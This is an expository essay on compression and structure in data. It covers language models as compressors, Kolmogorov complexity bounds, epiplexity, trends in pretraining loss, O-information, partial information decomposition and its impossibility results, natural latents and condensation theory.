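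Arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a compressed file. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The sender then keeps the part that belongs to the token that occurs and divides it in the same way for the next token. If three successive tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the final interval has a width of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. The sender transmits a binary fraction that identifies this interval, which takes −log2 0.1, or about 3.3 bits, plus at most about two more, which are negligible over a long text. The receiver runs the same model and makes the same divisions to recover the tokens.

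*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) made this connection widely known. In its experiments, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG, a specialised image format, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, a specialised audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla had learned enough about sequences in general to adapt to pixels and sound waves as it processed them.

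### Paying for the weights

Those percentages leave out the model. The receiver needs Chinchilla's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and at two bytes each they take up 140 gigabytes. Anyone who had to send them along with a gigabyte of text would be sending about 140 times as much data as the text itself. As a bound on Kolmogorov complexity, the full account is

K(x) ≤ L(x) + bits for the weights + bits for the decoding program.

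Leaving out the weights makes the comparison meaningless, because a network could store x in them and then predict it perfectly. If x is new to the network, L(x) is still informative, but it bounds K(x | weights), the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given the weights, rather than K(x).

A prequential code does not include the network's weights, because the sender and the receiver can each train the same network on the text encoded so far. Their copies stay identical as long as both computers do exactly the same arithmetic. Learning still adds to the code's length, because the network predicts poorly at the beginning, when it has been trained on little text.

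The program tufazip, written by He, combines the two approaches. In September 2026, it took second place in the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which ranks programs by the total size of the decoder and a compressed billion bytes of Wikipedia. It uses a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, with 163 million weights. At two bytes each, the weights would take 326 megabytes, about as much as gzip needs for the entire file. Instead, tufazip includes a smaller network of 34 million weights, trained in advance and compressed to 4.33 megabytes, about one bit per weight. The program copies the smaller network's two layers into the twelve layers of the large one, which then keeps learning as it processes the text.

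The total is 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.84 bits per byte of text. This is an upper bound on the file's complexity for a language that can run the decoder. gzip's bound is about three times as high. At least two-thirds of gzip's output is therefore redundancy that it did not remove, and nobody knows how much redundancy remains in the 105 megabytes.

### Looking for short programs and simple networks

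A language model can also write programs, which suggests a more direct approach. In *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), Yoran, Zheng and colleagues gave models a sequence and asked for the shortest program that prints it. The sequences came from text, audio, DNA and randomly generated programs. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two leading models of 2024, did poorly on all of them. A smaller model trained on sequences from the generated programs compressed such sequences better than earlier methods, but the improvement carried over poorly to real data. Current models program far better, so the scores are out of date. The test remains useful because it is easy to check that a program prints the sequence and to measure the program's length.

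Another approach is to search for a simple network. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, proved that there are description-length objectives for transformers with the following property. A network that minimises one compresses any data set to within a constant of the best possible length, in the limit as the network's size and running time grow. The proof relies on showing that transformers in this limit can do whatever a universal computer can, so the constant has the same origin as in the invariance theorem.

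They also built a version that ordinary training methods can work with, and tried it on a small algorithmic task. A simple solution that worked on new inputs scored better under the objective, but standard methods failed to find it when training started from random weights. The obstacle for this task was therefore the search. A low training loss doesn't guarantee that a network has found a short description, even when the objective rewards one.

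### Structure for an observer with limited time

Time limits can also change which patterns count as structure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines structure relative to an observer who can compute only for a time T. Among all probability models P that run within this time, take the one that minimises

(length of the program for P) + (average of −log2 P(x)).

The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, and the average code length is the data's time-bounded entropy. The rule is the usual two-part code with a time limit on the model.

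A pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed can produce a million bits of output with at most 256 bits of entropy. But to an observer with limited computing time, the output looks like noise, with a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and an epiplexity close to zero.

Deterministic computation can also create structure. The paper's experiments include cellular automata, rows of cells that all follow one simple rule. Some rules produce regular stripes, which are easy to predict and describe, so entropy and epiplexity are both low. Others produce apparent noise, with high entropy and little epiplexity. A third kind produces stable shapes that move and collide. An observer with unlimited time would need only the rule and the starting row, but one who cannot run every step has to learn how the shapes behave, which takes a longer program. The epiplexity can therefore exceed the length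 of the program that produced the data.

The time limit also weakens the objection that a universal computer could serve as the model for everything. To compute the probability of x, such a model has to run all the short programs that might print it. The number of these programs doubles with every extra bit of length, so within a fixed time the model can cover only very short ones.

In practice, one estimates epiplexity from a training run. Suppose a network reads a billion tokens once, with a loss that averages 3.2 bits per token over the run and ends at 3.0. The prequential code takes 3.2 billion bits. Encoding the same data with the finished network would take 3.0 billion, so about 200 million bits went into learning the model. This estimate depends on the network and how it learns. A network that learns slowly makes more errors during training, and the estimate includes some of that inefficiency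 as if it were structure in the data.

### Falling loss in the largest models

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its main models over four years, measured on text the models had not seen in training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the first and longest stage of their training as "training a compressor" on a large body of data, and proposes the loss as a common measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to a drop from 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token, so encoding a million tokens takes about 330,000 fewer bits.

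Most of the improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models on code from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then put the accumulated research and computing power to use within a few months. If so, the steep line reflects a backlog being cleared and is a poor guide to future speed. With so few models after the break, the data fit both a lasting acceleration and a temporary catch-up.

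Comparing models by their loss requires care because the loss depends on how a model divides text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions, so the loss per token can rise while the total code length falls. Measuring loss in bits per byte would avoid this problem. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

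The loss also doesn't measure much of what makes models useful. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz attributes the progress between them mostly to later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, likewise points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

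The Kolmogorov complexity of the test set, K(x), stays the same however good the models become. The falling loss is a falling upper bound on K(x | weights), because each new network allows a shorter description of the same test set. Some of that improvement may come from better general rules and some from training data that happen to resemble the test set more closely. The lower loss does not improve the known bounds on K(x) itself, because the weights take up far more space than a small test set.

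Some of the remaining loss may also come from structure that the network fails to capture. Codebases often contain hashes, strings of apparently random characters that a short program can compute from another file. If that file is also in the data, the hash adds almost nothing to K(x). But a network that makes each prediction with a limited amount of computation is very unlikely to predict the hash, so it needs nearly as many bits for each character as it would if the characters were random.

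## Measuring structure shared by many variables

Most data sets record many variables, but mutual information compares only two. Checking every pair can miss a pattern completely. Let A and B be independent fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and let C be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they agree. The only possible rows are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 1/4. In any two columns, all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally likely, so every pair has a mutual information of zero. Yet any two columns determine the third, so describing the columns together takes 2 bits per row, while describing them separately takes 3.

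A pattern can be even harder to find when it involves more variables. If we toss nine coins, record the results as bits, and add a tenth bit that is 1 when the number of ones is odd, any nine of the ten bits are independent. An analyst who examined every group of up to nine bits would therefore find no dependence.

### Total correlation, dual total correlation and O-information

According to *Hyperharmonic analysis for the study of high-order information-theoretic signals* (2020), the most popular non-negative extensions of mutual information to many variables are total correlation, which Watanabe introduced in 1960, and dual total correlation, which Han introduced in 1978. Total correlation is

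TC = H(X1) + … + H(Xn) − H(X1, …, Xn),

the number of bits saved on average by describing all the variables together instead of separately. For the XOR triple it is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. For three copies of one coin toss it is 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

Dual total correlation starts from the joint entropy and removes whatever belongs to one variable alone:

DTC = H(X1, …, Xn) − the sum of H(Xi | all the others),

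where H(Xi | all the others) is the average number of bits needed to describe Xi to someone who already has the rest. In the XOR triple, any two bits determine the third, so there is nothing to subtract and the result is 2 bits. For three copies it is 1 bit. With only two variables, both measures equal the mutual information.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, proposed taking the difference,

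O-information = TC − DTC.

Copies need many constraints to keep them equal but contain little randomness, so their total correlation is larger than their dual total correlation. The XOR triple has only one constraint and its variables share more randomness, so its dual total correlation is larger. A positive O-information therefore means that redundancy outweighs synergy, and a negative one means the reverse.

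| System | Joint entropy | TC | DTC | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR triple | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Three copies of one bit | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Two equal bits and an unrelated third | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An XOR triple beside three copies | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The main weakness of the O-information is that it can't distinguish the last two rows. It is zero when variables depend on each other only in separate pairs, which *Quantifying high-order interdependencies on individual patterns via the local O-information* (2021) counts as an advantage, but also when redundancy and synergy cancel, as in the last row. Adding TC and DTC instead of subtracting them gives the S-information, which measures the overall amount of dependence. It is 2 bits in the third row and 6 in the fourth.

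An older measure, interaction information, agrees with the O-information for three variables, apart from a difference in sign in some definitions. With four variables, it becomes hard to interpret. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, found that it is +1 bit both for three coin tosses and their parity bit, which is pure synergy, and for four copies of one toss, which is pure redundancy. The O-information is −2 bits for the first and +2 bits for the second.

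The O-information also takes little computation once the probabilities are known. It requires only the entropies of the whole system, of each variable, and of each set that leaves out one variable, or 41 entropies for 20 variables.

### Partial information decomposition

A balance of zero or −1 does not tell us how much redundancy and how much synergy a system has. Williams and Beer's partial information decomposition (PID) tries to measure each separately. It singles out one variable as the target T and treats the others as sources of information about it. With two sources there are four parts, called atoms:

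I(S1;T) = redundant + unique to S1

I(S2;T) = redundant + unique to S2

I(S1,S2;T) = redundant + unique to S1 + unique to S2 + synergistic

The information is all redundant if both sources are copies of the target, and all synergistic if the sources are independent coin tosses and the target is their XOR. In mixed cases, Shannon's theory gives the three quantities on the left of the equations, but there are four unknowns on the right. Someone has to define one atom, and the equations then give the other three.

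With three sources, redundancy and synergy can combine. Some information may be available from source 1 alone and also from sources 2 and 3 together, but not from 2 or 3 alone. Williams and Beer label this atom {1}{23}. Each label lists the smallest groups of sources that each provide the information, so no group contains another.

These labels form the redundancy lattice. The bottom label represents the information that every source carries on its own, and the top label represents the information that requires all of them together. One label is below another if every group in the higher label contains some group from the lower one. For example, {1}{2} is below {1}{23}, because anything available from source 2 is also available from sources 2 and 3 together. The redundancy at any point includes all the atoms at or below it. Once we have a measure of redundancy, we can calculate the atoms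 from the bottom up by subtracting the atoms below each point from its redundancy.

| Sources | Atoms | Equations from mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |

Eight sources produce more than 5 × 10^22 atoms, so a full decomposition is practical only for a handful of variables, unless the analyst merges some of them or knows that most atoms are zero.

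### Three answers for two coins

There are too few equations to determine the atoms without a definition of redundancy, and researchers have not agreed on one. Williams and Beer proposed taking each possible outcome of the target, finding the source that gives the least information about that outcome, and averaging these minimum amounts.

Now suppose the sources are two independent coin tosses and the target is the pair of results. Each source gives one bit of information about every outcome, so the minimum is always one bit, and so is the measured redundancy. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, objected that this does not capture redundancy satisfactorily. One source reveals only the first toss and the other only the second, so they give equal amounts of different information. They proposed the identity property, which requires that when the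 target is the pair of sources, the redundancy equal the mutual information between the sources. For two independent coin tosses, that is zero.

The BROJA measure, named after its authors' initials, has this property. It defines the unique information of a source as the smallest amount compatible with how each source separately relates to the target. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third measure, shared exclusions, gives 0.415 bits of redundancy for the same two coins. The three values, 1, 0 and 0.415 bits, come from exact probabilities, so their differences are not due to sampling error and more data would not reduce them.

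### Three bits in a total of two

Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved in *Reconsidering unique information* that no definition has all the properties people had asked for when there are three or more sources. Their example uses the XOR triple again, with A, B and C as the sources. The target is all three bits together, which contain 2 bits of information because any two determine the third.

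The target and the pair (A, B) determine each other, so they are equivalent. By the identity property, the redundancy of A and B is then their mutual information, which is zero. The same holds for A and C and for B and C, so every atom that two single sources share is zero.

Source A still gives one bit about the target, and B and C together give the same bit, because they determine A. This bit is not available from B or C alone, so it belongs in the atom {1}{23}. By the same reasoning, {2}{13} and {3}{12} also get one bit each. These three atoms add up to 3 bits, but the total is 2, so the other atoms must add up to −1 bit, and at least one of them must be negative.

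The theorem states that no measure of redundancy can have the identity property, satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and keep every atom non-negative. The axioms require only that the order of the sources does not matter, that the redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target, and that adding a source never increases redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new source contains one already listed. The contradiction arises because the lattice treats information like area. Three non-overlapping areas of size 1 cannot fit into an area of size 2, but three bits can be pairwise independent and still have a joint entropy of 2 bits.

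### A contradiction with two sources

The identity property is controversial, so dropping it might seem to be enough. Matthias and colleagues found a contradiction that does not need it and already appears with two sources. It involves three properties that mutual information has:

- Non-negativity: no atom is below zero.
- The target chain rule: the redundancy about a target with two components is the redundancy about the first, plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known.
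- Re-encoding invariance: relabelling the outcomes changes nothing.

Let the sources be A and B, and let the target consist of A and C. Suppose we learn A first. B carries no information about A, so the sources share no information about it. Once we know A, source A provides no further information about C, so the sources again share none, and the total redundancy is zero. Now suppose we learn C first. Neither source alone provides any information about C, so the first step again gives zero. But once we know C, each source determines A, so they share one bit of information about it. The redundancy is therefore 0 or 1 bit, depending on the order in which we list the target's components.

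Any two of the three properties are compatible, and weak forms of all three are enough to produce the contradiction. The only relabelling required is swapping the two components. Non-negativity can be replaced by two weaker rules: a source with no information about the target shares none, and two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it.

Matthias and colleagues consider re-encoding invariance the least negotiable property. Uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature should not depend on whether we measure it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. They would not require every measure to satisfy the identity property, and they think a measure may break the chain rule if it has a convincing practical interpretation. BROJA breaks the rule but has a plausible interpretation in terms of decisions. They also accept negative atoms if someone can explain what the negative values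 mean.

The shared exclusions measure gives the two sources of an XOR target a redundancy of −0.585 bits, and the negative value can be explained. Suppose the sources are two fair coin tosses that both come up 0, so the target is 0, and each of two observers sees one toss. Both observers know that at least one toss was 0. Three equally likely combinations fit this knowledge, and only one gives a target of 0. The shared knowledge is therefore misleading, because it lowers the probability of the true value from 1/2 to 1/3. The redundancy is the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, log2(2/3) ≈ −0.585. This explanation is coherent, but it is rather different from what most people mean by the amount of information that two variables have in common.

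### Whether the lattice is at fault

In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), Aobo Lyu, Andrew Clark and Netanel Raviv draw a more radical conclusion, constructing two systems that have the same atoms but different totals. Both contain three XOR triples. Source 1 holds the first bit of each triple, source 2 the second and source 3 the third. The target consists of the first bit of the first triple, the second bit of the second and the third bit of the third. Each target bit is available from one source alone or from the other two together, so the atoms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} get one bit each.

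In the first system, the triples are independent and the target contains 3 bits. In the second, the three target bits form an XOR triple, so the target contains only 2 bits. The atoms are the same in both systems because each target bit is available from the same groups of sources, so no formula can recover the total from the atoms. Lyu and colleagues propose adding explicit relations between atoms, for example with a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two nodes.

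This proof gives every target bit its own positive atom. Anyone who accepts negative atoms can correct the sum in the second system by assigning −1 bit to another atom. The result is therefore strongest against those who want atoms to be non-negative and their labels to keep their intuitive meaning. Matthias and colleagues reject any scheme in which the atoms do not add up. They argue that if a source's redundant and unique information do not sum to its mutual information with the target, the two parts should not be called redundant and unique.

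A companion paper, *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026), gives an explicit formula for two sources. It replaces S1 with an artificial variable that has the same relation to the target but is independent of S2 once the target is known. The unique information of S1 is what this variable adds about the target when S2 is already known. For three or more sources, the paper drops the lattice and measures only the unique information of each source and the synergy of all of them. This gives less detail than a full decomposition, but it avoids dividing the total among thousands of atoms.

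PID remains useful where a specific atom has a clear purpose. Matthias and colleagues mention neural networks that learn successfully when each neuron follows a rule based on PID quantities. For a general survey of a data set, total correlation and O-information are safer because they are calculated only from entropies and don't depend on any disputed definition.

### How common synergy is

Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) found in *Statistical Dark Matter* that synergy dominates most large systems when the probabilities are drawn at random, not just artificial examples such as XOR. A joint distribution for n bits is a list of 2^n probabilities. If every such list is equally likely, the average O-information falls without limit as n grows, by about 0.28 bits per additional variable. They found the same tendency for normally distributed variables. With three variables, about 63% of the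 possible correlation matrices have negative O-information. With eight, it took more than 1,000 random draws to find one system with positive O-information.

Their formulas also imply that this synergy is mostly of little use for finding a simple model. In a large random system of bits, the other variables together provide about 0.28 bits about each one. Using that information would require a separate prediction for every combination of the other variables, and with 31 variables there are over a billion combinations. The total correlation levels off at about 0.6 bits as variables are added. Some synergistic distributions, such as XOR, have a very short description, but a typical random one does not, much as a typical string has no short program.

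Common statistical models have the opposite bias. In a tree-structured model, each variable depends directly on at most one other, called its parent. Liardi and colleagues proved that the O-information of such a model is never negative. In a Markov chain, for example, where each variable depends only on the one before it, the O-information is the sum of the mutual informations between variables two steps apart. Synergy can appear when a variable has several parents, as C does in the XOR triple. Trees are popular partly because finding the best one is fast, whereas finding the best general network is NP-hard.

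Models based on pairs also lose synergy. Liardi and colleagues generated data from distributions with dependencies among three or more variables, then fitted the least structured model that matched the averages and pairwise relationships. The fitted means and covariances were within 1% of the originals on average, but the O-information was consistently too high and the S-information too low. Higher O-information alone could mean extra redundancy, but lower S-information means less dependence overall, and the combination suggests missing synergy. The XOR triple is the extreme case, since the fitted model is three independent coins and retains none of the pattern. Factor analysis, which explains many variables by a few hidden factors, showed the same bias, which grew as the number of factors fell.

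All these experiments used synthetic data. Liardi and colleagues state that nobody knows whether large real-world systems lean towards synergy as strongly as random ones. Evolution may favour redundancy because it protects organisms against errors and noise. Some physical systems, however, move towards critical states on their own, and synergy tends to be high in those states. Real systems are not random draws from all possible distributions, so the theorem about averages gives little reason to expect synergy in any particular data set. The finding about pairwise models is more useful in practice because it means a good fit to the correlations is not evidence that synergy is absent.

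Synergy can be measured without knowing what produced it. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, distinguishes statistical dependence among three or more variables from a mechanism that acts on all of them at once. Variables that never affect each other can show such dependence if something unobserved influences them all. For example, the XOR triple can arise when a hidden variable Z picks one of the four rows 000, 011, 101 and 110 at random, and A, B and C each copy their own digit from that row. Each of the three depends only on Z, so the four variables form a tree, with an O-information of +1 bit. If Z is missing from the data, the O-information of the remaining three is −1 bit.

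## Splitting a description into high-level variables

The variable Z in the last example is a latent variable, meaning that it is absent from the data but explains dependencies among the observed variables. Concepts such as "dog" or "temperature" seem to work similarly. Someone who knows that a photograph shows a dog can expect fur in one place and a tail in another. But a short description of some data need not contain any such concept, and two equally short descriptions might use quite different ones.

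### Shorter than the bit map

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if it gives a description shorter than the bit map, which lists every dot or digit one by one. His examples are frames of 900 dots that form black and white bars, with some dots flipped at random. If nine dots are wrong, naming each one takes about 10 bits, so describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer than 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a plain list of them would take about 2,200 bits, but an ideal code for that error rate needs only about 730, so the bars are still a real pattern. When half the dots are wrong, the bars no longer shorten the description.

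A pattern can be real in this sense even if nobody notices it, and the same data can contain several. One person may predict the dots from the plain bars and accept many errors, while another uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer. Dennett thinks both have found something real, since both would make money by betting on the next dot. Which pattern is better depends on how much the errors matter and how hard the calculation is.

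Dennett then turns to John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell becomes or stays on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, keeps its state if exactly two are on, and is off otherwise. Under this rule, a group of five cells called a glider reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four ticks. Another group, called an eater, destroys gliders that run into it and then returns to its original shape. The rule is defined only in terms of cells, which never move, yet people can predict much of what happens by tracking gliders and eaters. These predictions occasionally fail, for example when stray debris hits a glider.

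One can even build a universal computer from such parts, on a grid of about 10^13 cells. If that computer were playing chess, someone who knew this could predict much of the grid's future by working out the best move.

Dennett's criterion admits many patterns. In the frames, "the first ten dots are black" shortens the description a little, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows about the bars. James Ladyman and Don Ross therefore required real patterns to be non-redundant, meaning that anyone who ignores one loses information about the data. Suñé and Martínez argue in *Real patterns and indispensability* that Ladyman and Ross's definition does not enforce this requirement, and they propose a replacement based on conditional complexities of the form K(x|y).

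They also explain that a two-part code does not solve the problem because it separates all the structure in a data set from all the noise, whereas scientists usually look for one partial regularity at a time. For example, biologists study stretches of DNA in which a particular pair of letters is unusually common, although knowing where these stretches are is not nearly enough to reconstruct a genome.

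### When the laws are already the shortest description

Gliders are hard to count as non-redundant variables. A bit map of a 1,000 by 1,000 grid over a million ticks takes 10^12 bits. But the rule and the starting grid determine everything that follows, and together they take little more than a million bits. Once a description includes them, adding gliders cannot shorten the description of any later tick. If the physical world also has simple laws, the same argument seems to apply to dogs.

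The shortest program may not be readable. It has to look like a series of coin tosses, because compressing it would produce a shorter program. In *Condensation*, a review of the theory of that name, Demski (2025) warns that people imagine the shortest program as a beautiful scientific theory when it may be "an incomprehensible mess".

One reply is that observers rarely see the whole grid. Suppose someone watches a window of 20 by 20 cells for 100 ticks, which gives a bit map of 40,000 bits. Influences in the Game of Life travel at most one cell per tick, so events in the window can depend on a starting block of 220 by 220, or 48,400 cells. Listing the state of every cell in that block would take more bits than the data. If only a few gliders cross the window, describing an otherwise empty block with gliders in it takes far fewer bits. Picking one position out of 48,400 takes about 16 bits,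 so listing a glider's five live cells separately takes about 78. Once "glider" is defined, each one takes only about 20 bits, 16 for its position and 4 to choose among its 16 combinations of shape and direction. With several gliders, the savings soon exceed the bits needed for the definition.

High-level terms are also more useful when data are noisy, provided the description does not have to reproduce the noise. Dennett notes that people sometimes list every error, sometimes state only the error rate, and sometimes ignore errors. A description that is allowed to be inexact can leave out most of the starting grid and keep the gliders.

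Computing power matters even to an observer who sees everything. Predicting the chess machine's next move from the rule would mean updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or about 10^18 updates. Working out a good chess move takes far less computation. How much this difference matters depends on how one accounts for running time. Levin's Kt adds only about 60 bits for 10^18 steps, which hardly changes the comparison, but a fixed time limit like the one in the definition of epiplexity rules out the low-level method.

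People also seldom want the entire history. They ask, for example, whether a particular glider will reach a particular eater, and a program that must first print the whole grid is a poor way to find out. This seems to me the most promising reply because it does not depend on the observer being ignorant or slow, but it needs a theory of how to organise a description around questions.

### Natural latents

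None of these replies guarantees that two observers will choose the same high-level terms. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when their terms must be translatable. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X1 and X2, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable L is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given L, X1 and X2 are independent.
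- Redundancy: X1 alone nearly determines L, and so does X2. In symbols, H(L|X1) and H(L|X2) are both at most some small number of bits.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is the standard example. Either of two well-separated portions of the gas is enough to determine the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in one portion provide almost no information about those in the other.

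If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies the mediation condition, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. In the exact case, Alice's latent is a function of X1 and also of X2. Given Bob's latent, X1 and X2 are independent, so these two functions are independent as well. But they are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so Bob's latent leaves just one possible value for Alice's. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

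Only natural latents offer this guarantee. Bob might use X1 as his latent, since X1 and X2 are independent given X1. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of X1. Bob might also use X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 as well.

The result also holds approximately. Once Bob's latent is known, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell calculate an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. The batches are independent given the coin's bias, so by the theorem, knowing the bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

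Many pairs of variables, such as the rigged coins that agree nine times in ten, have no good natural latent. If we use one coin as the latent, the other leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it. If we use no latent, the coins' mutual information of 0.531 bits remains unexplained. An exact natural latent requires a feature that both parts always share and that accounts for all the dependence between them. Larger parts often help. For example, a batch of 500 rolls reveals a die's bias far better than a single roll does.

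Suppose a glider crosses two patches of the grid at different times, and nothing else connects the patches. The glider would qualify because its direction and timing can be worked out from either patch, and the patches are independent given that information.

The theorems are proved, but the claim that human concepts are mostly natural latents is a conjecture. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a few examples and that different neural networks tend to develop similar internal representations. Both facts fit the conjecture, though they could have other explanations. The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob already divide the world into the same two parts, and making that division is arguably much of what it takes to have concepts.

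An earlier essay by the same pair, *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024), applies the idea to shortest programs. A customer points at an unfamiliar drink and orders "one of those", and the bartender brings the right thing. Suppose the customer and the bartender each compress all the drinks of one kind into a string shared by those drinks, plus separate details for each drink. If each person's shared string contains everything relevant to more than one of the drinks, and only information that every one of them carries, then a short program can turn the customer's string into the bartender's, and another can do the reverse. This assumes that the two people already agree on what counts as a single drink and use the same programming language.

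### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from 2025, starts from the need to answer separate questions. Demski explains it with an information desk. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the answers are in notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The only thing to minimize is the amount of text the clerk fetches. A notebook on differential equations might be tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so that the clerk fetches the shared mathematics only once for a visitor who asks about both.

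In the probabilistic version, the notebooks are latent variables, and a latent's tags are its scope, the set of variables it helps to reconstruct. The latents that have a given variable in their scope must together determine it. The simple score of a question is the sum of the entropies of the latents the clerk fetches. The conditioned score is lower because it counts only what each latent adds to those with wider scopes. Neither score can be less than the joint entropy of the answers. Condensation is perfect when the conditioned score equals this minimum for every set of questions.

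*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools, and three more flips each pick one of two words from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The data contain 4 bits, one for the topic and one for each word. The table gives the number of bits the clerk has to read under four filing systems, including a single compressed block.

| Filing system | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
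|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| One compressed block | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic tagged only for words 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic tagged for all three | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Joint entropy | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The compressed block is as short as the best filing system, but retrieving one word from it takes more work than necessary. Only the last system is perfect, and it contains the topic as a separate variable.

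*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* splits any excess over the minimum into two parts. One is dependence between latents that the hierarchy of scopes doesn't capture. This accounts for the extra bit when someone asks about words 1 and 2 and each word has its own notebook. The other is uncertainty about the latents that remains once the answers are known. For someone who asks only about word 1, the block contains 2 bits of this kind.

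### Whether two condensations must agree

According to Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, Eisenstat proved that perfect condensation requires each latent to be a function of any single variable in its scope, and allows latents to depend on each other only through latents with wider scopes. If two condensations of the same data are both perfect, then for any scope, the latents with that scope or a wider one in one condensation together determine the corresponding latents in the other. Individual latents need not match, because the two condensations may divide the same information differently between levels.

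The argument for a pair of variables is the same as for natural latents. Either variable alone determines the latents that the pair shares in one condensation. The two variables are independent given the latents they share in the other condensation, so those latents must determine the ones shared in the first.

Real models are rarely perfect. Eisenstat's more general theorem limits how much uncertainty remains about a group of latents in one model, given a somewhat larger set of latents from the other. The limit is low if the data nearly determine the latents and the hierarchy captures nearly all the dependence between them. Gillen and Chiang illustrate this with 36 points in four clusters. A single point gives a fairly good estimate of its cluster's position, so a model with a latent for each cluster's position comes close to the minimum score on most questions.

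*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a condition called almost perfect condensation, under which a small set of latents in one model determines each latent in the other. If the scopes also differ enough, the latents match one to one. Eisenstat presents these results informally and admits that the examples so far are rather artificial. A random walk shows why one-to-one matching may be too strong a requirement. If two people summarise the walk by its position at different sets of times, it takes several positions from one summary to pin down a position in the other. It is an open question how far this extends to more realistic systems with structure at every scale.

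Demski objects that the notebook model ignores the computation needed to answer a question, and that its assumptions about tags and simultaneous questions are hard to justify independently. If visitors asked only one question at a time, the optimal system under the model would be a separate compressed notebook for each question, with no shared concepts. Counting storage as well as retrieval might make shared concepts worthwhile again.

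The program-based version also handles fractions of a bit poorly. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70% of the digits are ones. An ideal code needs 0.88 bits per digit, but a notebook for a single digit needs at least one whole bit, so knowing the proportion of ones saves no space. Putting many digits in one notebook recovers the saving, but then someone who wants one digit has to read them all.

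Kirchner tried the score on features from language models up to the size of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Some features came from a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's internal state with a few active features from a large set. Others came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the state varies most. On artificial data with seven known yes-or-no concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also beat PCA on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

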